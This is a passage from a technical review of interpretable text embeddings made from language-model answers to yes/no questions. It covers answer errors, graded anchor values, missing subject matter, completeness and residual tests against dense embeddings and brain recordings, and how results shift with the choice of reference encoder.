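Tang and colleagues penalized questions similar to those already chosen, which tests the effect of overlap fairly cleanly because the penalty doesn't change the number of ones in each vector. The penalty improved medical retrieval by about three points and raised the similarity score on BIOSSES, a set of biomedical sentence pairs, from 75.60 to 79.66. The retrieval result is better evidence, because BIOSSES contains only 100 pairs. Clustering stayed at 44.9, perhaps because grouping papers by field needs only broad distinctions, which the overlapping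 questions already made.

### Wrong answers

Suppose half of all texts should get a yes on some question, and the answering model is right with probability $p$ whatever the text is about. The information its answer carries about the correct one is

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\ \text{bits}.$$

A perfect answer carries 1 bit of information. An answer that is 96% accurate carries at most 0.76 bits about what the question measures, and one that is 90% accurate carries at most 0.53. A hundred answers with 90% accuracy therefore carry no more information than 53 perfect ones.

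If the mistakes are independent, more questions can compensate for them. Two texts can be compared by the share of questions on which they have the same answer. An error rate of $e$ multiplies the expected difference in this share between one pair of texts and another by $(1-2e)^2$, which is 0.64 at 10% errors. The factor is the same for every pair, so the expected ranking doesn't change, and adding questions averages out the remaining noise. Accuracy therefore rises more slowly but can reach the same level.

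Mistakes that depend on the text are more damaging because they recur. The overlap formula also applies to them. If mistakes on different questions correlate at 0.1, averaging over a thousand questions reduces them no more than averaging over ten questions whose mistakes are independent.

Benara and colleagues tested how accurately their answering models and GPT-3.5 answer yes/no questions on 54 classification datasets. The questions included whether a text contains irony, asks for a quantity or is spam. They describe the average accuracy as fairly high, but it was poor on some datasets and lowest for "Is the input about math research?", where it was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The models answered yes to most of the texts that were not about math research, which came from other quantitative fields such as chemistry. Further questions about mathematics would probably get wrong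 answers on the same texts. These datasets are harder than the one in the brain experiment because their texts average over 50 words instead of ten.

In the brain experiment, the choice of answering model mattered about as much as the number of questions. The table shows the mean correlation with the recordings across three listeners.

| Source of the answers | 376 questions | 518 questions | 674 questions |
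|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.104 | 0.108 | 0.105 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.112 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, examples in the prompt | 0.108 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Average over models and prompts | 0.111 | 0.115 | 0.116 |

With 674 questions, averaging the answers gains only 0.002 over the best single source, which is too small a difference to be sure of with two test stories. The gain over Mistral is larger and appears for all three listeners. Averaged answers to 376 questions predict better than Mistral's answers to 674. Part of the gain from averaging may come from averaged answers being able to express degree, since they can lie between 0 and 1, rather than from correcting mistakes.

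Benara and colleagues also trained RoBERTa, a small encoder, to answer all 674 questions in one pass. They trained it on LLaMA-3's answers for about 123,000 ten-word passages, and it matched 88.5% of LLaMA-3's answers on passages from the test stories. If the questions were balanced and the mismatches random, each RoBERTa answer would carry only about 0.49 bits of information about LLaMA-3's answer. Yet the mean correlation fell only from 0.114 to 0.111. They explain that each prediction combines many questions and many passages, so single mistakes have little effect. Noise in the recordings probably also hides part of the loss in accuracy.

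Keeping the small model's probability of a yes instead of rounding it raised the correlation to 0.113. The whole gain came from listener S03, whose score rose from 0.132 to 0.142, while S02's stayed the same and S01's fell by 0.003. The probability also measures how sure the model is of a yes, which is not quite the same as how strongly the passage has the property. A value of 0.7 for "Is time mentioned in the input?" means that the model is unsure, not that the passage is 70% about time.

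The classifiers in CQG-MBQA match 96% of GPT-4o-mini's answers, but this is a smaller improvement over 88.5% than it appears, because most of those answers are no and a classifier can match many of them without reading the text. Suppose GPT-4o-mini gives 100 yeses among 1,000 answers. A classifier that always outputs no would agree with it 90% of the time. Another classifier might output 120 yeses, including 90 of the 100 correct ones. It would make 40 mistakes, 30 wrong yeses and 10 missed ones, so its agreement would be 96%. A quarter of its yeses would be wrong, as they are for CQG-MBQA. Its answers would carry about 0.29 bits each, compared with 0.76 bits for a balanced question with the same agreement.

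Wrong yeses matter most when a person reads the shared yeses to see why two texts count as similar. If a quarter of the yeses are wrong, independently in each text, both answers are right for only 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of the shared yeses. The 96% also measures agreement with GPT-4o-mini, which makes mistakes too. Sun and colleagues put up to 20 questions about a text in one prompt, so one misreading of the text could make several answers wrong, and the classifiers would learn to reproduce those errors.

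### Loss of degree

A recipe that mentions vitamins once and an article entirely about vitamins both get a yes on "Does the text mention vitamins?", so the embedding loses the difference between them even if every answer is right.

*LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) replaces yes/no answers with graded values. It uses a few hundred "anchor texts" chosen from the collection that Sun and colleagues had used to generate their questions. Each entry of an LDIR embedding is the cosine similarity between the dense embeddings of the text and one anchor. In one of the paper's examples, the title of a paper on recognising names in text scores 0.76 with an anchor on the same subject and 0.36 with an anchor about antenna design.

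Wang and colleagues chose the anchors by farthest point sampling, which adds texts one at a time, each as far as possible from those already chosen. The table gives the scores with AnglE as the encoder.

| Embedding | Entries | Similarity | Retrieval | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQG-MBQA | 9,614 yes/no | 77.60 | 29.97 | 35.48 |
| LDIR | 200 graded | 81.99 | 45.57 | 38.39 |
| LDIR | 500 graded | 82.82 | 46.68 | 38.67 |
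| AnglE | 1,024 dense | 85.93 | 56.19 | 42.11 |

With 500 graded entries, LDIR closes nearly two thirds of CQG-MBQA's gap to AnglE on similarity and retrieval, and about half of it on clustering. Wang and colleagues varied the number of anchors from 20 to 800 and found that LDIR's accuracy also improves little after about 200. The remaining gap depends on the encoder. On retrieval, LDIR with 500 anchors is about 5 points behind the dense embedding when both use SBERT, and 15 points behind when both use ModernBERT.

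The choice of anchors also shows the effect of overlap. Anchors from the centres of k-means clusters did worst, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the anchors being too similar to one another. Farthest point sampling was generally best for short lists, but random selection matched it with 800 anchors.

LDIR's lead over CQG-MBQA comes only partly from using graded values instead of yes-or-no answers. Each graded entry is also a direct measurement of AnglE's vector, so 500 of them preserve much of that vector whatever the anchors are about, just as random phrases did for images. A fairer comparison keeps the anchors and changes only the values, as Wang and colleagues did by setting the 25 highest entries to 1 and the rest to 0. The similarity score fell from 82.82 to 75.87 with 500 anchors and from 81.99 to 71.34 with 200. Even these drops overstate the effect of rounding, because the method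 also discards all differences among the lower entries.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues report scores of about 80 for several "binary" measures, an apparently much smaller loss. They probably used these measures to compare each text with the anchors, which leaves the entries of the embedding graded. Two of the measures, Jaccard and Dice, scored 79.49 and 80.07. These two always rank pairs of 0/1 vectors in the same order, so their scores would have been equal if they had been used to compare the finished embeddings.

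Adding entries can recover some of the information about degree that is lost when values are 0 or 1. Going from 200 to 500 anchors raises the score by 4.5 points with these values, but by only 0.8 with graded ones. Written questions could recover degree more directly by using several cut-offs: whether a text mentions vitamins, whether vitamins take up at least half of it, and whether they are its only subject. Distinguishing ten degrees takes nine such questions, but the usual filters for near-duplicates would probably delete most of them because their wording would be so similar.

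The main objection to graded values is that they are harder to interpret. Oda and colleagues argue that different people may understand them differently, and Wang and colleagues concede that relatedness to an anchor is less explicit than an answer to a question. An example from Tang and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell from the values what an embedding records. They embedded a note about a patient with chest pain and a history of lung cancer. The anchor with the highest value, 0.53, was a personal story that begins with chest pains and ends with a pregnancy test. The third highest, at 0.50, was a horoscope for people born under the sign of Cancer.

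Wang and colleagues tried to make the values more specific by using four encoders, trained separately on grammar, similarity, sentiment and inference. The resulting 800-entry embeddings averaged 61.39 on three similarity datasets, compared with 74.44 for CQG-MBQA and 81.38 for the ordinary LDIR with 500 anchors. On this evidence, graded values keep their advantage only when each one measures vague, overall relatedness.

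### Missing subject matter

If no question's answer depends on which vitamin a text discusses, a passage about vitamin D and one about vitamin K can have identical vectors. Answering the questions accurately doesn't separate the two passages, and neither does adding a thousand more questions about diet in general. This may be why sixteen times as many general questions closed only 9% of the gap on the medical collection NFCorpus.

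Tang and colleagues tried to supply the missing subjects from an ontology, a structured catalogue of the concepts in a field. They used the Unified Medical Language System, which gives different terms for the same concept a common identifier. They grouped five million paragraphs from medical papers into 2,500 clusters, identified the medical terms in each cluster and looked up the corresponding concepts. A language model then used the concepts' names and descriptions to write contrastive questions like those in CQG-MBQA. The prompt excluded questions about a text's form, such as whether it discusses methods.

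They also ran the same procedure without the ontology, which separates the ontology's effect from that of the other changes. For all three embeddings in the table, trained classifiers answer the questions.

| Task | CQG-MBQA | Medical questions, no ontology | Medical questions, with ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering (5 datasets) | 41.07 | 42.91 | 43.61 |
| Similarity (BIOSSES) | 54.97 | 57.77 | 61.88 |
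| Retrieval (6 datasets) | 26.40 | 30.94 | 32.15 |
| NFCorpus alone | 9.74 | 15.35 | 15.74 |

The medical questions raise the retrieval score by 5.75 points, but the ontology accounts for only 1.21 of them. The rest comes from other differences between the two systems, including the medical corpus, the medical encoder, the model that wrote the questions and the prompt. On NFCorpus, the ontology adds 0.4 points. It helps more when the closest questions are marked instead of answered. With the penalty for overlap, it raises the retrieval score from 37.69 to 41.10, and the score on a collection about COVID-19 from 54.29 to 64.65. That method compares the wording of a question with the text, so a question that names the right disease has a direct advantage.

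Tang and colleagues kept the total number of questions fixed. They found that different questions gave higher accuracy at that number, but they didn't test how many of these questions could be added before accuracy stopped rising.

A small clustering test by Benara and colleagues also suggests that what the questions are about can matter more than how many there are. GPT-4 wrote 25 questions for each of four datasets: film reviews, news, emotions and financial reports. They first used all 100 questions on every dataset, then had GPT-4 pick the relevant ones for each, about 26 on average. Their clustering score is the average distance between texts from different classes minus the average distance between texts from the same class. The score doubled with the shorter lists, from 0.095 to 0.191. The gain was largest for financial reports (0.084 to 0.292) and small for emotions (0.046 to 0.057).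 When texts are compared without fitting a model to weight the questions, questions about other subjects mostly add noise.

It is hard to tell from the scores how much accuracy is lost because the questions miss a subject and how much because yes/no answers don't record degree. Tang and colleagues also tested LDIR with 500 anchors on their medical tasks. It scored 39.13 on retrieval, seven points more than the classifiers' answers to 8,855 medical questions, even though its anchors included a horoscope. The medical questions scored 3.6 points higher on clustering. Graded values can apparently hold some information about a subject that none of the anchors is about, whereas yes/no answers need a question on that subject.

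Marking the closest questions as 1 raises the score but makes some of the answers wrong. For the patient with chest pain, one of the top three questions is whether there is evidence of a bacterial infection of the heart. The note mentions no infection, so the correct answer is no, but the question is close enough to the text to be marked 1. That 1 helps place the note near other texts about the heart, but it would mislead a doctor who read it as a statement about the patient.

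Questions about specific terms could in principle fill the gaps, but it would take many of them because most terms are rare. Suppose each search depends on one of 10,000 terms, and a term's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. Questions about the 100 most common terms would then cover 53% of searches, and questions about the top 1,000 would cover 76%. Covering the remaining 24% would take another 9,000 questions. The accuracy curve would look nearly flat well before the end, although every added question would still help with some searches. BM25, which matches words, scores 32.08 on NFCorpus without any questions, while the best of Tang and colleagues' embeddings scores 25.09.

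## Tests of what the added questions recover

The scale of the score can make the accuracy curve look flat while new questions are still helping. It can also make the gap to the dense embedding look small even when the questions don't capture most of what that embedding does.

### Points, errors and completeness

Suppose a classifier gets 97% of cases right with questions and 99% with a dense embedding. The gap is only 2 points, but the questions lead to three times as many errors (3% against 1%). On a harder task, if the accuracies are 70% and 75%, the gap is 5 points, but the questions lead to only 1.2 times as many errors (30% against 25%).

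The same effect can flatten an accuracy curve. If each tenfold increase in the number of questions halves the error rate, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%, accuracy rises by 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25. The curve seems to level off even though each increase removes half of the remaining errors.

Ludan and colleagues' classifier trails fine-tuned GPT-3.5 by 14 points on patents and 19.5 points on fake news. The two gaps differ much more when measured as ratios of errors, with the classifier making 1.4 times as many errors as GPT-3.5 on patents and 4.9 times as many on fake news.

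Error ratios are unreliable when both accuracies are close to 100%. On 1,000 test items, 97% accuracy with the questions and 99% with the dense classifier mean 30 errors and 10, a ratio of 3. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 1.5 to 6 if the two sets of errors are independent. Wrong test labels can also distort the ratio. If 0.8% of the labels are wrong, only about 2.2% of the answers from the questions and 0.2% of those from the dense classifier are real mistakes, and the true ratio is about 11.

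A third scale takes guessing into account. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a completeness score for sets of concepts. Applied to questions, it is

$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{questions}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{dense}} - A_{\text{chance}}}.$$

Guessing among ten equally common classes gives 10% accuracy, so if the question-answer embedding scores 74% and the dense embedding 90%, completeness is (74 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.8. With two equally common classes, guessing gives 50%, so the same scores give a completeness of (74 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.6.

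The original definition is stricter about how the prediction is made. Yeh and colleagues train a small network to turn the concept scores back into the original model's internal activations. The model's remaining layers then make the prediction, rather than a new classifier trained on the scores.

One of their examples also shows why a flat curve can mislead. The input consists of $m$ independent coin flips, and the label is whether the number of heads is odd. Any $m-1$ of the flips have a completeness of 0, because the last one can always reverse the label, so a researcher who stopped one question early would see no progress. Completeness reaches 1 only when all $m$ flips are included.

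Information leakage can make completeness too high. Debole and colleagues trained concept bottlenecks to use 39 other concepts to predict the recorded gender of celebrities in photographs. One version learned its concepts from yes/no answers by LLaVA-Phi3, a model that processes images and text. It reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.95, the same as a bottleneck trained on human annotations. But its concepts matched the human annotations much less closely, scoring 0.51 compared with 0.75 for the bottleneck trained on those annotations.

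Leakage here is how much better the learned scores predict gender than the true values do, starting with the concepts that should reveal least about gender. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage was 0.99 for this version and 0.41 for the one trained on annotations, although the two would have equal completeness scores.

Measuring completeness from the accuracy of equally many random concepts, instead of from chance, removes some of this inflation. On CIFAR-10, VLG-CBM scores 88.55% and random concepts score 67.55%. If a dense classifier scored 94%, VLG-CBM's completeness would be 0.94 measured from chance but 0.79 measured from the random concepts.

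### Fitting the task on both embeddings together

None of these scales can tell whether the questions and the dense embedding get the same cases right for the same reasons. A residual test, which Nastase had expected to find in the study of the 35 questions, looks at this more directly. In full, it fits the task three times, on the answers, on the dense embedding and on the two joined into one long vector. If the scores are $S_A$, $S_D$ and $S_{AD}$, then

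$$\text{dense adds} = S_{AD} - S_A, \qquad \text{answers add} = S_{AD} - S_D.$$

The invented scores below show the main outcomes.

| Answers | Dense | Both | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 80 | Neither adds anything, or the test is too insensitive to show it |
| 70 | 80 | 80 | The dense embedding has useful information that the answers lack |
| 80 | 70 | 80 | The answers cover everything the fit can use from the dense embedding |
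| 70 | 75 | 82 | Each has something the other lacks |
| 70 | 80 | 76 | The joint model overfits, so the test is inconclusive |

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) explains why subtracting one score from the other isn't enough to show what a representation adds. Its example is a hypothetical representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it ambiguous, as with "run". Because most words aren't ambiguous, this representation would score lower than a plain list of words, even though it contains exactly the information the list lacks. Similarly, a dense embedding can score lower than the questions and still contain information they miss.

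The choice of test changed the results for ELMo, an older language model. Subtracting the score of fixed word vectors showed 0.04 bits less information about part of speech in ELMo's second layer than in its first. Fitting each layer together with the word vectors gave a difference of 0.02 bits.

Repeating the three fits at several question-set sizes would measure what the added questions recover. If the dense embedding's contribution shrinks towards zero as $m$ grows, the new questions are capturing what the shorter list missed. If its contribution stays constant while $S_A$ rises, the new questions may be adding information that the dense embedding lacks.

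Each published test starts from one fixed list. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (Kolling and Toneva, 2026) uses fMRI recordings of seven people listening to stories. Four language models gave each content word graded scores on 65 properties, such as motion, duration and pleasantness, using ten tokens (words or parts of words) of context. These scores are the readable features, and the dense embedding came from a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B.

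| Features | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| 65 properties | 2.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 3.9% |
| Both | 3.9% |

This result is close to the second row of the table of outcomes. LLaMA2 explains about 98% of what the properties explain. It also explains a further 1.1 percentage points of variance that the properties miss, which is 29% of LLaMA2's total. The properties add only 0.07 percentage points to what LLaMA2 explains, though this addition is positive for all seven listeners.

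The 29% may reflect LLaMA2's longer context rather than information that readable properties can't express. LLaMA2 used 256 to 512 preceding words, while the properties used ten tokens, and Kolling and Toneva point out that matching the context lengths would separate the two explanations. The estimate of the properties' own contribution might also be too low, because the joint model apparently uses a single ridge penalty for both sets of features, which can limit the influence of 65 properties beside thousands of dense numbers.

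Kolling and Toneva also removed properties from the list, and no single removal reduced the shared part by more than about 3%. Removing the 20 most important properties together reduced it by 27%, although the reductions from removing each one alone add up to only 17%, because related properties can substitute for one another until all of them are removed. Testing questions one at a time therefore understates what a group contributes. They seem to have ranked the properties on the same test story they used to measure the loss, so the 27% may be somewhat too high.

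*Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues, 2026) reports a residual test with actual yes/no questions. GPT-4 answered 56 questions about each word of a podcast, at three context lengths. The readable model also included five other kinds of features, ranging from the sound spectrum to grammar, and each kind had its own ridge penalty. The dense embeddings came from three speech models, and the brain data came from electrodes in nine patients.

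The readable features accounted for nearly all the variance that the speech models' early layers explained, and for a substantial majority of it in later layers. They missed more of it in larger speech models. The questions were only one of six kinds of features, so this result doesn't measure how much the questions alone recover.

Shared variance can also come from properties other than meaning, such as word rate. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* reports that word position, word rate and fixed word vectors account for over 80% of what GPT-2 XL explains in one brain dataset, over 85% in another and nearly 100% in a third. Kolling and Toneva add up the scores of all words within each scan, so a scan with more words tends to have higher totals on every property. Including word rate in all three fits would show how much of the shared variance remains.

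### Answers computed from a dense embedding

In CQG-MBQA and in Oda and colleagues' hierarchy, small classifiers compute every answer from AnglE's vector. Let $X$ be the text, $E$ its dense vector and $A$ the answers. The information that $E$ and $A$ together carry about the text can be split in two ways:

$$I(X;E) + I(X;A \mid E) = I(X;A) + I(X;E \mid A).$$

The answers depend on the text only through $E$, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, which leaves

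$$I(X;A) \le I(X;E).$$

By the data-processing inequality, the answers can't contain more information about a passage than its AnglE vector does. If AnglE gave two passages the same vector, all 9,614 answers would be the same for both. Training the classifiers on GPT-4o-mini's answers doesn't change this, because it adds information about what the questions mean, while the classifiers' only input from a new text is still its AnglE vector.

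A simple classifier can still do better on the answers than on the dense vector. Suppose one number in the vector records whether a review uses words of praise, another records whether it is ironic, and the four combinations are equally common. The opinion is positive for sincere praise and for ironic criticism. A linear classifier on the two numbers gets at most three of the four combinations right. A small neural network can combine the numbers to answer "Does the writer like the product?", and a linear classifier on that one answer gets all four right. Sun and colleagues' classifiers are networks of this kind.

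*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes the same distinction with encrypted messages. In the usual mathematical sense, an encrypted message contains full information about the sender's plans, but nobody can use that information without decrypting the message. Computation can therefore increase the information that a reader with limited computing power can use, but not the total. *Data Checklist* (2024) applies the idea to features, which also make existing information easier to use without creating any.

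The inequality rules out little in practice, because a dense vector usually contains a very large amount of information. Hewitt and colleagues note that giving every sentence its own number would preserve all the information in the sentence, although a simple classifier could not use the numbers. Two different texts rarely get identical vectors of 1,024 real numbers, so AnglE's vector may identify the text almost completely. Its similarity score of 85.93 comes from one simple readout, the cosine, and answers computed from the same vector could in principle score higher.

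When a language model reads the text itself, as in Benara and colleagues' experiments, its answers are limited by that text, such as a run of ten words, rather than by the dense embedding. If a residual test shows that answers computed from AnglE's vector improve on AnglE in a linear fit, they have made the vector's information easier to use, whereas a language model's answers that improve the fit may also have added information the vector lacks.

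### Dense embeddings of the same size

CQG-MBQA's embedding has more entries than AnglE's but takes up fewer bits. Its 9,614 entries are yes-or-no answers that take one bit each. AnglE's 1,024 entries are numbers that usually take 32 bits each, for a total of 32,768 bits, more than three times as many. A fair comparison has to match the number of entries, the number of bits or both.

One way to get shorter dense embeddings is Matryoshka training, named after the nested Russian dolls. If $z_{1:k}$ is the first $k$ numbers of the vector, training minimises the sum of the errors at several lengths,

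$$L(z_{1:64}) + L(z_{1:128}) + \dots + L(z_{1:1024}),$$

so the encoder learns to put the most useful information first. A user can then cut the vector short without retraining.

Ponel and colleagues' eight-number vectors kept 79% of the full similarity score and 6% of the retrieval score. They take up 256 bits, so their storage is roughly comparable to that of the shortest list in Oda and colleagues' hierarchy, which has an estimated 210 questions and reaches 78% of AnglE's similarity score and 11% of its retrieval score. The encoders and test collections differ, and the eight numbers may not need 32 bits each. Even so, a few hundred bits seem to support rough similarity but very little search, whether or not a person can read them.

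For brain data, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) combines equal size with the residual test. Before each joint fit, it uses singular value decomposition to reduce the dense representation to the same number of dimensions as the one it is compared with, keeping the directions in which the vectors vary most. The paper calls the resulting estimate of the dense representation's own contribution conservative, because those directions aren't necessarily the ones that best predict brain responses. It compared the dense representation with word embeddings and human similarity judgements, but the same procedure would work for a list of questions.

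The second way to shrink a dense vector is to keep only the sign of each number, 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. AnglE's vector would then have 1,024 one-bit entries, the same format as 1,024 yes/no answers. To match a longer list of answers, one can also take the signs of random combinations of AnglE's numbers.

With the same number of bits in both embeddings, the gap splits into two parts:

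$$A_{\text{dense}} - A_{\text{questions}} = (A_{\text{dense}} - A_{\text{one-bit}}) + (A_{\text{one-bit}} - A_{\text{questions}}).$$

The first part is the accuracy lost by rounding to one bit, and the second is the accuracy lost by using these questions instead of unreadable directions. For example, if a one-bit version of AnglE scored 54 in retrieval, rounding would account for 6 points of the 30-point gap between AnglE and CQG-MBQA, and the questions would account for the other 24.

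A calculation with random directions suggests how large the first part might be. Suppose the right passage is at an angle of 45 degrees to the query, a competitor is at 48 degrees, and the two passages are 60 degrees apart. Only bits on which the passages differ can affect their order. The estimated difference between the two angles therefore has a standard error of about

$$180^\circ \times \sqrt{\frac{60/180}{m}},$$

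which is 3.2 degrees with 1,024 bits and 1.1 degrees with 9,614. The competitor overtakes the right passage about 18% of the time with 1,024 bits but only 0.2% of the time with 9,614.

If margins of this size are typical, the yes/no format explains very little of CQG-MBQA's retrieval gap, and most of the gap must come from the choice of questions and how the classifiers answer them. But if a wrong passage is only 1 degree further from the query than the right one, a ranking based on 9,614 bits still puts the two in the wrong order about 17% of the time. Scoring one-bit AnglE vectors on the same collections would show how much rounding reduces retrieval accuracy.

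### A moving reference

The gap also depends on which dense encoder is used as the reference. In 2024, Sun and colleagues tested several encoders on the same tasks. The table gives each encoder's score minus CQG-MBQA's, so a negative number means CQG-MBQA scored higher.

| Dense encoder | Similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −22.8 | −7.2 | −19.1 |
| SimCSE, supervised | 2.3 | −4.5 | −2.8 |
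| SBERT, newer version | 2.4 | 3.4 | 21.2 |
| AnglE | 8.3 | 6.6 | 29.7 |
| OpenAI | 4.7 | 7.6 | 31.8 |

With the added questions, the embeddings match SimCSE, a 2021 method, on clustering and retrieval, but their retrieval score is about half that of AnglE or OpenAI's encoder. Sun and colleagues describe CQG-MBQA as comparable to many advanced dense models, which is fair for similarity and, against the older encoders, for clustering.

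Later papers, including those by Wang and colleagues and Oda and colleagues, have mostly kept AnglE as a reference. This makes the question lists comparable with one another, but it doesn't show how they compare with the best current encoders.

These scores aren't directly comparable with a newer encoder's leaderboard average because the tests differ. Sun and colleagues searched only a 1% sample of MS MARCO's development set, which is why AnglE scores 90.43 there. Their news collection isn't part of MTEB, and MTEB now has a second English version with a different selection of datasets.

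The other five retrieval collections (ArguAna, FiQA, NFCorpus, SciDocs and SciFact) come from the standard MTEB suite. On these, CQG-MBQA averages 23.5, AnglE 49.3 and OpenAI's encoder 51.2. Newer encoders' averages are comparable with these if they come from the same versions of all five collections.

A better encoder widens the gap less if it also raises the question score. Suppose a new encoder scores 5 points higher than AnglE. If the answers still come from AnglE's vectors, the gap grows by 5 points, even though the questions capture as much as before. If classifiers trained on the new encoder's vectors raise the question score by 3 points, the gap grows by only 2.

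The floors fitted to Oda and colleagues' scores also depend on which encoder is the reference. When OpenAI's encoder replaces AnglE, the implied floor falls from 6.6 to 3.0 points for similarity and rises from 21.6 to 23.4 points for retrieval.
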